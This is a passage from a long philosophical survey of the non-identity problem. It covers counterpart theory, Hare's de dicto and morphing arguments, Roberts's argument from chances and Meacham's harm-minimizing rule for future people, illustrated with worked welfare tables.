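This might seem to give everybody a complaint, since any child could have had a cleverer or more musical counterpart. Wrigley replied in 2012 that parents harm a child if they select her to function below the normal human range, but only fail to benefit her if they pass up a chance to select above it. A child could therefore complain that her parents chose deafness, but not that her memory is ordinary. Wrigley returned to such claims in *Modality and counterfactuals* (2022), when discussing genome editing.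 Editing an embryo is an easier case than Ann's, because the egg and sperm are the same either way, so Kripke's view gives no reason to think the unedited child would have been someone else.

Ann's case depends on which similarities would make Beth her counterpart. Wrigley thinks only some similarities should count, because if any possible creature could be your counterpart, we would have "abandoned any useful means of specifying individuals" (quoted in Williams 2013, *Possible Persons and the Problem of Prenatal Harm*). He considers having the same parents a reasonable kind of requirement. He also recognizes that the list of similarities must be long enough to distinguish your counterparts from your sister's.

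That last requirement is hard to meet, because Beth resembles Ann about as much as a sister would. A list strict enough to separate Ann's counterparts from those of her sisters will probably exclude Beth, and a list loose enough to include Beth will also include any younger sister born to the couple later. Lewis's rule that the closest candidate is the counterpart may not pick Beth either. If the couple wait and have two daughters, the younger might be genetically closer to Ann than Beth is. Beth is then Ann's counterpart only if being the first child matters more than genetic similarity.

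Rejecting Kripke's view is also not enough to refute claim 4, because Parfit relies only on what would have happened. To reject the claim, Wrigley needs a positive reason to count Beth as Ann's counterpart. Defences of the claim that appeal to origin essentialism, also called gamete essentialism, do need Kripke to be right. Kahn (2025) argues in *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, among others, defends the claim this way.

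### Whether there is a sharp line around a person

In *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, Wolf (2009) tries to weaken the link between genes and identity. If a hospital altered the DNA in every cell of a patient's body and left her otherwise unchanged, he argues, she would remain the same person, and would still own her house and owe the hospital its fee. He then imagines that the child born to your parents on your birthday had looked and acted exactly like you, but had different genes, which only a laboratory could detect. He sees no more reason to call this a different child than if you had been born with a different nose.

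These examples show that genes alone may not settle who someone is, but Ann and Beth differ in much more than their genes. The patient is the same person after the treatment because one life continues through it, but no life continues from Ann to Beth. The imagined child is like you in every visible respect, whereas Beth would lack Ann's impairment and probably have a different face and temperament too.

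Wolf's more ambitious argument is that the boundaries between possible people are too vague for the fine distinctions that the non-identity problem requires. Whatever characteristics make Ann the person she is, a tiny change in them would leave her the same person and an enormous change would not, but there may be no exact point at which she stops being Ann. Wolf pictures a space with one dimension for each characteristic and Ann at the centre. The farther a possible child is from the centre, the less true it is that this child is Ann, until eventually it is false.

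But a vague boundary can still have things clearly outside it. A man with a full head of hair is not bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. Parfit had already allowed for such vagueness. According to Williams, Parfit asked whether a child conceived a few seconds earlier or later, from the same egg but a different sperm, would have been him, and thought the question might have no answer. He therefore relied on the weaker claim that a child conceived a month earlier or later, from a different egg as well, would not have been him. Wolf would have to show that even a child from both a different egg and a different sperm is a borderline case.

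If Beth is a borderline case, there is no fact of the matter about whether Ann would have existed if her parents had waited, and so none about whether conceiving now was bad for her. This weakens the parents' defence, because they can no longer insist that they harmed nobody, but it doesn't allow Ann to insist that they harmed her.

Wolf is comfortable with the idea that truth comes in degrees, though he says his argument does not need it. If it were half true that Beth is Ann, we would naturally count half of Ann's loss, or 2.5 instead of 5. But that would make the reason to wait for a healthy child too weak for Wolf, who accepts Parfit's No-Difference View, on which this reason is as strong as the reason to cure a child already in the womb.

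So Wolf also needs his other claim, that "the same person" has several senses and the right one depends on our purpose. In the strictest sense, every property counts, and Wolf would have been someone else if he had stubbed his toe on the way home. We don't use that sense when we talk about obligations. If you fail to return books you borrowed from trusting friends, and they become bitter as a result, you can't justify keeping the books by saying that you owe them only to trusting people.

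In a much coarser sense, a child may be just "John and Mitzi's fourth child". A lawyer needs only that description if a will leaves money to their fourth child. It fits whether the couple conceives today or in two months, and whether they have a boy or a girl. Wolf thinks moral theory should choose the sense we use for moral questions. Since he accepts the No-Difference View, he chooses one coarse enough to treat the possible children as the same. A critic may suspect that he has assumed the answer in choosing the standard.

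Parfit had dismissed the related view that descriptions such as "his mother's second child" settle who someone is as too implausible to discuss. He was the second of three children, so on this view, if his mother had not conceived when she did, he would have been his own younger sister. Wolf replies that whether Parfit would have been that girl depends on the sense of "identity" in use. In many ordinary senses he would not have been, but if his mother had left something to her "second child", his place in the family would be the relevant fact.

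Wolf supports a coarse moral standard mainly with the example of a man who rolls boulders down a mountain for fun and crushes the foot of a hiker on the path below. The man owed it to anyone who might be on the path not to do this, even if he didn't know who they were. That is right about whom he had a duty to, but it doesn't explain what makes the result a harm. The hiker can complain because she herself would otherwise have had two good feet. Ann's parents likewise had duties to whatever child they were going to have, but Ann has the hiker's complaint only if she would otherwise have been better off.

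### From the same genes to the same home

Williams gives a reason for using counterparts even when the egg and sperm stay the same. She accepts a psychological view of personal identity, on which someone remains the same person through chains of memory, intention and character. On this view, a foetus is not the same person as the adult it becomes, because it has no such chains. A different upbringing would have produced a different psychology, and therefore a different person. If Williams had lost her parents in infancy, gone to live with an uncle in Volgograd and become a Russian-speaking gymnast, the gymnast would not have been her.

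Taken strictly, this view implies that thalidomide harmed none of the children born in the 1960s with limbs malformed by their mothers' use of the drug during pregnancy. If even small changes in development produce a different person, a child with healthy limbs would have been somebody else. Williams avoids this conclusion by treating possible people who grow from the same genome as counterparts. An affected child then has a counterpart with healthy limbs, and can say that the drug harmed her.

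If Williams is right, we already compare people who are not strictly identical when we talk about injuries in the womb, and it is fair to ask why we should compare only those with the same genes. But this argument depends on the psychological view. Someone who thinks she was once a foetus, because she is the same living organism, can explain the thalidomide cases without counterparts. She also has a principled reason not to extend the comparison to Ann and Beth, who come from different fertilised eggs and so are never the same organism.

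Williams loosens the genetic requirement in steps. A mutation in the gene BRCA2 can cause cancer in adulthood, and if doctors could repair it in an embryo, the resulting child would presumably have much the same psychology. So some genetic difference is tolerable. She then considers a weaker rule, based on Parfit's claim about a month's difference, that a counterpart must share at least half of the person's genome. She says this still excludes a child conceived from another egg and sperm five months later. That is doubtful if the rule is about how much two children inherit in common. Full siblings share half on average, with some pairs slightly above and some slightly below, so Beth would have about an even chance of passing the test.

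Williams herself thinks a cut-off at half is arbitrary, and compares two girls her parents might have had. One has none of her genes but looks, acts and lives exactly as she does. The other has her genome, but with an extra chromosome in some cells that causes severe learning difficulties. Under a purely genetic rule, only the second girl could be her counterpart. Williams finds this bizarre, so she adds environmental counterparts, who share things such as a womb, parents, siblings, culture and period of history.

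This is the strongest argument yet for pairing Ann with Beth, who would be born a month apart and grow up in the same home. In Williams's own example, a couple must wait five months to avoid having a child with a painful disability, and she says cautiously that some of the lives open to each possible child might be similar enough for the two to be counterparts. But the more an impairment shapes a child's life, the less that life resembles the one her healthy counterpart would have led. If the pairing depends on similar upbringing and psychology, a severely impaired child may have no complaint, even though a mildly impaired child clearly has one.

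### How far context can stretch a similarity

Two years later, in *How Might I Have Been?*, Cooper looked for the limits of what a person could have been, because these also limit what she can sensibly regret or blame on others. If a vitamin taken early in pregnancy could have prevented ugliness, an ugly person can sensibly wish that her mother had taken it. But suppose scientists could turn human embryos into white rhinos. A pregnant woman who wondered whether her baby would have a better life as a rhino could not find an answer just by learning more about rhinos.

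Cooper does not think origins can set the limit. If a person had to come from exactly the same matter, her father's diet would help determine who she was, since his sperm are made from his food. If she had to have exactly the same genes, even a change in DNA that has no effect on the body would produce someone else. If we ignore such changes for that reason, we seem to care about the effects rather than the genes. If we allow small differences in origin, we face the same puzzle as with the table made from gradually different wood.

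Cooper sees two options. One is to accept bare identities, as some philosophers do, so that two people could have exchanged all their properties and still been themselves. On that view Ann might have grown from Beth's egg and sperm, but we could not tell whether she had from anything we could discover about the child. The other is counterpart theory, where Cooper agrees with Lewis that context and our interests decide which similarities count.

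Cooper is most interested in the context in which people plan their lives. In her example, Luke and Alan have similar jobs and girlfriends, and both girlfriends have to move away for a couple of years. Luke cares most about his girlfriend and considers only futures in which they stay together, while Alan cares most about his career and considers only futures in which he keeps it. When each man plans, his counterparts are the possible people who share his deepest cares. Cooper thinks this explains what someone may mean by saying that being deaf is essential to who she is. When she plans, she counts only deaf people as her counterparts.

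This fits poorly with a complaint about conception, because whether parents had harmed their child would depend on attitudes the child formed years later. A deaf woman who hates her deafness would have a hearing counterpart, but one who values it would not. Cooper says we usually judge other people by different standards, such as their bodies or memories. But Ann and Beth never share a body or a memory, so these standards do not favour pairing them either.

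Cooper can't think of any relevant similarity that would make the rhino her counterpart, and concludes that she could not have been turned into a rhino before birth. So letting context determine which similarities matter does not make everything possible, because there must still be some relevant similarity.

### A different father, and three centuries later

The case of Parfit's 14-year-old girl is harder than that of Ann's parents. If she waited and had her first child ten years later with a different man, that child and the son she actually has would share about a quarter of their genes by descent, as half-siblings do. They would also grow up in different decades and probably in different homes. For Wolf these differences don't matter, because "her first child" still fits both children, but they match poorly under a standard based on genes or upbringing.

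Williams's young cousin once threw down her tennis racquet and asked what she would have been like "if daddy wasn't my daddy". Counterpart theory leaves more room for this question than Parfit did, but what a child imagines may differ from what would have happened. As a girl, Williams imagined that her father was a king. The princess she pictured had golden curls and rosier cheeks but otherwise looked much like her and had her character. A real daughter of her mother and a king might have shared neither her looks nor her character. We can easily imagine a counterpart with a different father if we keep everything else about the child the same, but a woman who waits ten years to have a child can't do that.

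In the policy case, the possible people don't share even a mother. Three centuries after a government chooses Depletion, nobody alive has the same parents or grandparents as anyone who would have lived under Conservation. If genes determine the counterpart of a woman whose town has run out of water, the closest match may be someone on another continent who happens to resemble her, and comparing their welfare would show us little about what the policy did to her. If the way people live determines it, the closest match may be someone else who is short of water, and the comparison will hide the damage. If we ignore everything the policy affects, we have almost nothing left to compare.

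Williams accepts that neither genes nor environment will help here. To handle her own case, which is set two hundred years after the decision, she adds decisional counterparts. If a person exists only because of a decision, that person's counterparts are the people whose existence would depend on the same decision if it had gone the other way. Williams's three kinds of similarity apply as follows.

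| Choice | Same genome | Similar upbringing | Existence depends on the same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's delay | No | Probably | Yes |
| A different father ten years later | No | Only in part | Yes |
| A policy, three centuries on | No | No | Yes |

The relation in the last column covers every case because it doesn't require the people themselves to be alike, but it also doesn't pair each person with a single counterpart. Suppose Depletion leads to two people with welfare levels of 2 and 8, and Conservation to two different people with levels of 3 and 12. Welfare is higher under Conservation for both the worse-off and the better-off person. But each person has both people in the other outcome as counterparts. The person at 3 under Conservation therefore has a counterpart at 8, so she can say that Conservation harmed her. Comparing her with the average of her counterparts doesn't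 help, because that average is 5, which is still higher than 3.

Wolf avoids this by treating everyone our choices will affect as, for moral purposes, the same population under either policy. We can then say that future people as a group would be better off under Conservation, but the person-affecting principle requires someone for whom Depletion is bad, and the group's loss does not show how much any one person has lost. Also, if Depletion leads to eight billion people and Conservation to ten billion, two billion of the people under Conservation have no counterpart under Depletion. Wolf raises this problem in his final note and says he believes it has a natural solution, but does not give it. Meacham's rule, published in 2012, pairs people one to one and does not require the two people in a pair to be alike.

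## Comparing whoever fills a role, and comparing chances (2007 to 2013)

Someone can think that conceiving now was bad for a child without pairing Ann with Beth as counterparts. Two other replies accept that the couple would have had a different child if they had waited. Caspar Hare's *Voices from another world* (2007) compares whoever fills a role, such as the couple's first child, in each outcome. Melinda Roberts's *The Non-identity Fallacy* (2007) compares the chances a person had before anyone chose.

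### A particular person, or whoever fits the description

Harrington (2022), in *Assessing the Person-Affecting Approach to the Non-Identity Problem*, explains the distinction behind Hare's reply using a Secret Service agent's duty to protect the president of the United States. The duty can be understood de re ("about the thing"), as a duty to one particular man, such as Joe Biden, or de dicto ("about what is said"), as a duty to whoever holds the office. It is most naturally understood de dicto, because it passes to the next president on inauguration day.

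The sentence "Conceiving now was worse for the couple's first child" has two readings. Read de re, it is about Ann, and it is false if she would never otherwise have existed. Read de dicto, it compares the first child the couple have with the first child they would otherwise have had, and it is true because Ann's welfare is 5 and Beth's would have been 10. Wolf also relied on descriptions such as "first child", but he used them to loosen what counts as the same person, whereas Hare changes only what counts as being worse for someone.

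De dicto comparisons often don't matter. Hare retells a joke in which Zsa Zsa keeps her husband young and healthy by getting a new one every five years. This is good for "her husband" de dicto, but a wife should care about the man she married. If you befriend someone who has cancer, your newest friend is less healthy than your newest friend would otherwise have been, but that is no reason to avoid the friendship.

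Hare therefore needs a case in which de dicto concern is clearly proper. His example is Tess, a state safety officer who introduces tough rules on seat belts. A year later, injuries in car accidents are less severe. A critic points out that most of the past year's victims would not have had an accident without the rules. Accidents depend on split-second timing, and the five seconds these drivers spent fastening their seat belts put them in the path of a particular bicycle or truck. So the rules were worse, de re, for most of the people who got hurt.

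Tess has still done her job well. In Hare's view, this is because her job was to make things de dicto better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be. He thinks prospective parents are in a similar position. They should care about their child's health before any particular child exists, and they can't do this by caring about Ann or Beth, since their decision settles which of the two will exist.

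### Why people who never exist might count

Moral actualism is the view that only the interests of actual people, past, present or future, affect whether an act is wrong. It implies that Beth's welfare cannot count against the couple's choice to conceive now, because she never exists if they do. Hare objects that actualism makes the moral status of an act depend on whether somebody performs it.

Suppose a couple could conceive a child whose life would be miserable, with a welfare level of −5. If they conceive her, she is actual, so her suffering counts and they have acted wrongly. If they don't, she is not actual, so her suffering doesn't count and it would have been permissible to conceive her. When the couple asks whether they may conceive her, the answer therefore depends on whether they will.

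An actualist could instead judge each option by the people who would exist if the couple took it. That makes conceiving the miserable child wrong whether or not they do it. But suppose a couple must have one of two miserable children, one with a welfare level of −5 and the other with −10. Both options are bad for the child they produce. To explain why the couple should have the child at −5, we have to consider the other child's greater suffering, even though she will never exist if they choose well.

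Hare concludes that what would have happened to the person in your position sometimes matters, even if that person never exists. The argument against actualism supports only part of this conclusion. It gives us a reason to consider Beth's possible welfare, but believers in impersonal value also consider it, without thinking that the couple's choice was bad for anyone. Hare relies on the comparison with Tess to support the claim that the choice was worse for "their child".

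### Objections to the comparison with Tess

Parfit had considered and rejected the reply from descriptions in 1984. His example was a general who makes sure "his side" always wins. He might do this by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, but only the first way shows any military skill. Parfit accepted that a girl who waits to have a child makes things better for "her child" in a similar sense, but he thought this reading appealed to no familiar moral principle.

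According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Wasserman's 2008 criticism of the reply also concerns the gap between the de dicto description and what makes the choice wrong. We can agree that the couple's first child is worse off than their first child would have been and still ask what the parents did to Ann that makes their choice wrong. Wasserman had written in 2006 that an unavoidable difficulty may seem a "perfectly acceptable price to pay" for a life the child could not have without it. Ann can accept the de dicto comparison and still say this about her own life. Shamik Dasgupta later made related objections about what people can wish for and when they deserve compensation.

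Tess's case supplies the missing principle only if her duty is de dicto, and Valentina Urbanek argued in 2010 that it need not be. As Harrington explains, Urbanek thinks that Tess has a duty to drivers, which she fulfils by making any accident they have less serious. Tess can therefore tell each driver, including those who crashed because of the delay, that she reduced that driver's risk of dying in an accident, which is a benefit de re. Ann's parents could not have given her a comparable benefit, because no precaution would have reduced her own risk of impairment.

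David Boonin raised a different problem in 2014. Suppose an accident will either reduce one person's health from 100 to 80 or reduce another's from 60 to 50. The first person would end up healthier but lose more. If Tess steered accidents towards healthy people, the average victim would end up healthier, but she would have done her job badly. So her duty must be to reduce what victims lose. But Ann has lost nothing, because she never had good health for her parents to take away. She is worse off than Beth only in ending up at a lower level, and raising the level at which victims end up was not what made Tess's success morally important.

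*Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem* (Räsänen 2023) answers Boonin with a case in which the final level of health does seem to matter. Lisa, a water inspector, finds that bacteria have contaminated the supply. If she does nothing, everybody will fall ill. She can instead send the water to Suburbicon, where some people's health will fall from 100 to 90, or to Shacktown, where some people's health will fall from 80 to 75. Räsänen thinks she should choose Suburbicon, even though its residents lose more, because the victims will end up as healthy as possible. By the same principle, a woman choosing between an embryo that will become a blind child and one that will become a sighted child should choose the second.

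Many people will agree about Lisa, but perhaps because they want to protect the weak. The residents of Shacktown exist whatever she does, so this is an ordinary de re concern for people who are already badly off. To test the principle, suppose that the victims in Suburbicon would fall from 100 to 80, and those in Shacktown from 80 to 79. Suburbicon's victims would still end up healthier, so on Räsänen's principle, Lisa should still send the water there. But she would then be imposing a loss of 20 to avoid a loss of 1, which is much harder to accept.

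Boonin also imagines a new doctor with twice as many applicants as she can accept. If she should make "my patients" as healthy as possible, she should turn away sick applicants. Räsänen replies that the doctor is giving benefits, whereas Lisa is protecting people from harm, and that having children is more like Lisa's case. He supports this with the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. He takes the asymmetry to show that when we create people, we care more about avoiding harm than giving benefits. However, the asymmetry gives a reason against creating someone only if her life would be miserable, and Ann's life is well worth living.

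### Which description to use

Ann's parents might later have a second child. Suppose that if they conceive now, their second child will be Clara, whose welfare will be 10. If they wait, they will have Beth and then Dora, whose welfare will be 6. Which choice is worse de dicto then depends on which description of the child we use.

| Description | If they conceive now | If they wait | Better choice for whoever fits |
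|---|---|---|---|
| Their first child | Ann, 5 | Beth, 10 | Waiting |
| Their second child | Clara, 10 | Dora, 6 | Conceiving now |
| Their worse-off child | Ann, 5 | Dora, 6 | Waiting |
| Their better-off child | Clara, 10 | Beth, 10 | Neither |
| Their child with an impairment | Ann, 5 | Nobody | No comparison |

Every row describes the same four possible people. A defender who says which comparison matters needs a reason to prefer one description, and the reason cannot simply be that this description gives the right verdict.

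Haramia (2014), in *Roles and Responsibilities*, looks for that reason in the responsibilities that come with a role. A father who deliberately feeds his child paint chips, causing brain damage, has failed as a parent. Haramia thinks a man may also have failed as a parent if he knowingly conceives a child with the same level of mental functioning when he could have had a healthy one. She uses the role to find a comparative harm. For choices like Depletion, the relevant role is that of a steward for later generations.

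This rules out arbitrary descriptions such as "the nearest person to my right", which nobody has a special duty to look after. It does not decide between the first two rows of the table, because parents are as responsible for their second child as for their first. They could weigh the first child's gain of 5 from waiting against the second child's loss of 4. But that amounts to comparing totals of 15 and 16, which they could do under an impersonal theory without the concept of de dicto harm.

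Räsänen accepts that his view gives parents some reason to have the best-off child they can. He thinks this reason becomes an obligation only when the difference is large, as between a blind child and a sighted one, and not when one possible child would have slightly better eyesight than the other. He also thinks a woman whose eggs could produce only blind children does not wrong her child by having one, since nobody better off could have filled the role.

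### Roberts's argument from chances

Urbanek defended Tess by looking at each driver's chances. Roberts applies a similar idea to people who do not exist yet. In her view, an act harms a person if the agent could have given that person more welfare by acting differently. This comparison uses how well off the person could have been, which may differ from how well off they would have been. If a gunman shoots you in the arm, and would otherwise have shot you in the heart, you are better off than you would have been. He has still harmed you, because he could have chosen not to shoot.

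Roberts imagines Jaime, who lives long after a community has chosen Depletion. Suppose Jaime's welfare is 4, and would have been 10 if the community had chosen Conservation and he had still existed. The usual argument is that Depletion wasn't worse for him, because he would almost certainly never have existed under Conservation. But just before the community chose, he was also extremely unlikely to exist under Depletion, since under either policy generations of couples had to meet and conceive at exactly the right moments.

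Suppose Jaime's chance of existing was one in a trillion either way. Roberts counts non-existence as a welfare level of zero, so Jaime's expected welfare is that chance multiplied by his welfare if he exists.

| Policy | Chance that Jaime exists | His welfare if he exists | His expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | 1 in a trillion | 4 | 4 trillionths |
| Conservation | 1 in a trillion | 10 | 10 trillionths |

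Conservation gives Jaime the higher expected welfare. Roberts thinks the usual argument goes wrong by comparing Jaime's actual welfare of 4 under Depletion with his expected welfare of 10 trillionths under Conservation. This uses our knowledge of how the future turned out for one policy but not for the other. Jaime's chances of existing under the two policies don't need to be equal. With these welfare levels, Conservation is better for him in expectation as long as his chance under it is more than 40 per cent of his chance under Depletion.

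Roberts supports this with the example of a lottery. Just before the draw, an official steals from the jackpot. The theft takes 20.73 seconds, and that timing affects which balls come out. William wins what is left. If the official had been honest, the draw would have happened at a slightly different moment and William would almost certainly have lost. It still seems that the official harmed him. She could not tell beforehand how long the theft would take, so an honest draw would have given him the same tiny chance of a bigger prize. For example, instead of stealing, she could have taken deep breaths for about as long.

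Some courts have also treated a reduced chance as an injury. Roberts cites an American case from 1983 in which a patient's chance of surviving lung cancer fell from 39 to 25 per cent after a late diagnosis. The patient would probably have died anyway, but one opinion in the case recognised the lost chance as harm.

The main objection is that Jaime complains about what happened to him, and equal chances beforehand do not show that he would have been better off if the community had conserved resources. In that case, he would almost certainly not have existed. Roberts replies that harm depends on what the agents could have done, as in the case of the gunman. But the gunman knew how to leave you unharmed, whereas no government could have known how to conserve resources and still produce Jaime. The lottery is closer to Jaime's case in this respect, but William already existed and had a ticket,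 which gave him a claim to a fair draw for the full jackpot, while Jaime had no such claim before he existed.

The size of the harm is also unclear. Jaime's expected loss is 6 trillionths, which seems too small to explain what is wrong with Depletion. The difference between his two possible welfare levels is 6, which is large enough, but he would have gained those 6 points only in an outcome that was almost certain not to occur. Roberts leaves open which figure measures the harm.

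The argument also depends on how many people each policy would produce. Suppose Depletion led to three times as many people as Conservation, making Jaime three times as likely to exist. His expected welfare would then be 12 trillionths under Depletion and 10 trillionths under Conservation. Depletion would no longer be worse for him in expectation, even though everyone's quality of life would be just as low as before.

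### Why the argument does not help Ann

If Ann's parents conceive now, the egg from which she would grow is available, and her chance of existing might be one in a hundred million. Her expected welfare is then 5 hundred-millionths. If they wait a month, that egg will have died, so her chance of existing and her expected welfare are both zero. Conceiving now is therefore better for Ann, both in expectation and in fact. Waiting could give her higher expected welfare only if her parents had some practical way of preserving the egg.

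In a chapter of *Harming Future Persons* (edited by Roberts and Wasserman, 2009), Roberts accepts this result. She calls cases like Depletion and Kavka's pill case "can't-expect-better" problems. In her "can't-do-better" problems, such as Parfit's pair of medical programmes, the person could not physically have existed without the impairment. Roberts concedes that a woman who could have waited for her condition to pass does not harm her disabled child by conceiving now, and argues that we can accept that the woman does nothing wrong.

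This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that Ann's parents did wrong, or who agrees with Parfit that the two programmes are equally worthwhile. Roberts's reply can handle Depletion but not a month's delay, whereas counterpart relations based on upbringing handle the delay well and Depletion poorly.

Hare later applied reasoning about chances to Ann's case as well. In *The Limits of Kindness* (2013), he discusses a rescuer who can row left and save someone in three hours, or row right and save someone else in two and a half. For all the rescuer knows, each person is equally likely to be on either side, so rowing right gives each of them the same chance of rescue as rowing left, and a shorter wait if they are rescued. Hare concludes that the rescuer should row right.

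Ann's parents are in a similar position, because they don't know which egg will be available this month and which next month. As far as they can tell, each possible child is as likely to result from conceiving now as from waiting, and whichever child they had would have a better life if they waited. Roberts finds no outcome in which Ann herself could practically have been better off, but Hare's argument relies only on the parents' uncertainty.

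One may doubt that uncertainty should make so much difference. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a rival view that lets you defer to your better-informed self. On this view, if the parents would have no preference between a good life for Ann and a better life for Beth once they knew all the facts, they need not have one now. Hare prefers his own view but calls the choice between the two views "a difficult, open problem".

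### Hare's argument from small changes

Hare's other argument does not depend on the parents' ignorance. Hare (2009), in *The ethics of morphing*, describes sequences of possible outcomes across which one person gradually turns into another. The argument combines three assumptions:

- Anybody could have been very slightly different in any respect.
- A decent person prefers an outcome in which someone is better off, if everything else is equal.
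- If you rationally prefer B to A and C to B, you should also prefer C to A.

A hypothetical sequence of 501 outcomes starts with Ann at a welfare level of 5 and ends with Beth at 10. Each child after Ann has a slightly different face, temperament or genes from the child before her, a slightly milder impairment, and welfare that is 0.01 higher. Since each child is someone the child before her could have been, each step makes somebody better off, and a decent person should prefer each outcome to the one before. After 500 steps, that person should prefer Beth's outcome to Ann's.

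As with the tables made from gradually different wood, each child is a counterpart of the one before, but Beth need not be a counterpart of Ann. Hare can therefore agree that Ann would not have existed if her parents had waited, and still say that they should have preferred Beth. In his 2013 book, he also restates the argument for readers who reject counterpart theory.

The argument does not show that waiting would have been better for Ann, so it gives her no complaint of her own. It supports what Hare calls anonymous benevolence. Under this principle, we compare the best-off person in one outcome with the best-off person in another, then the second-best-off, and so on, ignoring who they are. We should prefer an outcome if some positions in it are better and none are worse. When both outcomes contain the same number of people, this supports much the same judgements as Parfit's Same Number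 Quality Claim.

It also has consequences for people who exist either way. Suppose Ruth's welfare is 10 and Sam's is 4 in one outcome, while Ruth's is 5 and Sam's is 10 in another. The best-off person has 10 in both, but the worst-off has 4 in the first and 5 in the second. A sequence could gradually turn Ruth as she is in the first outcome into someone just like Sam in the second, with no change in welfare. It could also turn Sam as he is in the first into someone just like Ruth in the second, with a gain of 1. So we should prefer the second outcome, though the real Ruth loses 5 and the real Sam gains 6. Hare uses sequences like this to defend trading one person's losses against another's gains, which many philosophers distrust.

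Anonymous benevolence, applied to families, requires parents to prefer that a slightly happier stranger had existed instead of their own baby. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks loving parents could reasonably stop at the last child in the sequence who could have been their baby. They may prefer that outcome to the next one because they love their actual baby, not each successive child.

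Hare answers that someone deciding which outcome to bring about should ignore what she knows about which outcome is actual. This fits Ann's parents before they conceive, when they have no actual child to love. The reviewer doubts that it removes the difficulty in general. A woman might remember a deaf son but come to suspect that a demon planted the memories and that her real son is a happier boy who can hear. She might still reasonably hope that the son she remembers is real.

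A further objection applies even before conception. Ann's parents can have Ann or Beth, but they can't choose any of the 499 children in between. The reviewer suggests that perhaps we are required to prefer an option only if it is better for somebody than another available option. Each small step meets that condition when both of its outcomes are available, but a direct choice between Ann and Beth may not, since neither exists in the other's outcome. Hare holds that adding or removing an option you would not have chosen should not change your choice. On the reviewer's view it can, because a particular person might have been better off under the extra option.

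## Meacham's rule for pairing people across outcomes (2012)

Under Hare's anonymous benevolence, Ann's parents should wait, but Ann has no complaint if they don't. Meacham wanted a theory on which she does have a complaint. He started from requirements that Parfit had failed to satisfy all at once in *Reasons and Persons*. These were that a theory of what we owe to future people should solve the non-identity problem, avoid two results that Parfit named the Repugnant and Absurd Conclusions, and solve the Mere Addition Paradox, a puzzle about three populations.

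Meacham's theory combines the Harm Minimizing View, which evaluates options by how far people fall short of the best they could have had, with a rule for determining who counts as whose counterpart. For simplicity, Meacham limits the theory to choices with finitely many options and people, in which the agent knows exactly what each option would lead to.

### Harm as a shortfall from a person's best

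Suppose first that the same people will exist whatever the agent does. A person's peak welfare is the highest welfare she has in any available outcome. An option harms her by the difference between her peak welfare and her welfare under that option, and the option's total harm is the sum of these harms for everyone who exists in it. Under the Harm Minimizing View, an option is permissible if and only if no other available option does less total harm.

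In Meacham's example, one option leaves two people at 10 each, and the other puts the first person at 15 and the second at 0.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's welfare | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Second person's welfare | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Harm | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 10 = 10 | |

The agent must choose option 1, even though it harms the first person by 5. So "harm" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. An agent who does the right thing may still harm someone, and may do so merely by not benefiting her. Like Roberts, Meacham compares a person's level with the best she could have had, not with what she would otherwise have had. The two comparisons agree when there are only two options.

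For a fixed group of people, the option with the least harm is always the one with the most total welfare. This is because an option's harm is the sum of everyone's peaks minus the sum of everyone's welfare, and the peaks add up to the same figure for every option (25 in the example). The view therefore agrees with total utilitarianism in these cases, and how evenly people share the welfare makes no difference. If the first person could have 21 under option 2, option 1 would do 11 units of harm and option 2 would still do 10, so the agent would have to choose option 2 and leave the second person at 0.

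Meacham grants that a theory of this kind fails to capture many of our moral intuitions about rights, justice and equality. He suggests either explaining these intuitions away, as utilitarians often try to, or building some of them into the theory, for example by letting what people deserve affect how we measure their welfare.

### People who exist in only some outcomes

The view is more distinctive when the options lead to different people. Suppose an agent could create someone with a welfare level of −5 who exists in no other outcome. Meacham treats her as having a level of 0 wherever she doesn't exist, so her peak is 0 and creating her does 5 units of harm. If we looked only at outcomes that contain her, her peak would be −5 and creating her would do no harm.

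The zero counts only towards the peaks of people who exist under the option being assessed. Someone who doesn't exist under an option adds nothing to its harm, however good her life would have been. So if a person exists in only one outcome, with welfare *w*, the harm to her there is 0 when *w* is positive and −*w* when *w* is negative.

Meacham applies this to a choice between creating nobody and creating two people, one at welfare level 5 and one at −5. Creating nobody does no harm. If the agent creates both, the happy person is at her highest available level, but the miserable one is 5 below hers, so the agent must create nobody. The answer would be the same if the happy person's level were 500.

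The theory yields the procreation asymmetry through two kinds of harm, which Campbell (2026) distinguishes in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*. A person suffers comparative harm if she exists under two options and is worse off under the one the agent chooses. She suffers existential harm if her life has negative welfare and she would not have existed under an alternative. Nobody can suffer either kind without existing, so failing to create a happy person harms no one.

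Some philosophers object that existence cannot be worse for anyone than non-existence. If it were, non-existence would have to be better for the person, and it is hard to see how anything could be better for someone who doesn't exist. Meacham thinks others have answered this objection. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, says only that the view must "at least formally" treat non-existence as zero, because otherwise a miserable life would not count as a harm.

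Other critics reject the verdict itself, because they think the agent may create the pair at 5 and −5 and ought to create them if the happy person's level is 6. Meacham does not share these intuitions, though he says his own are not very strong. Anyone who thinks one person's happiness can make up for another's misery when both already exist will want to know why it can't when the agent is deciding whether to create them. Under the theory, it can't because the miserable person has a complaint if the agent creates her, while the happy person has no complaint if the agent doesn't create the pair.

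Treating non-existence as zero causes further problems when outcomes are uncertain. Thomas considers two ways of extending the Harm Minimizing View to uncertain choices. One is to minimise expected harm. But nearly every child has some tiny chance of a miserable life, so having a child carries some expected harm that having none avoids. Under this rule, having a child would be permissible only if it spared someone else a greater harm.

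Meacham briefly suggests the other way, which is to work out harm from each person's expected welfare. Thomas objects with a case like this one, in which Eve's existence depends on the choice.

| Option | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | Does not exist |
| C | 15 | Almost certainly does not exist, but has 15 if she does |

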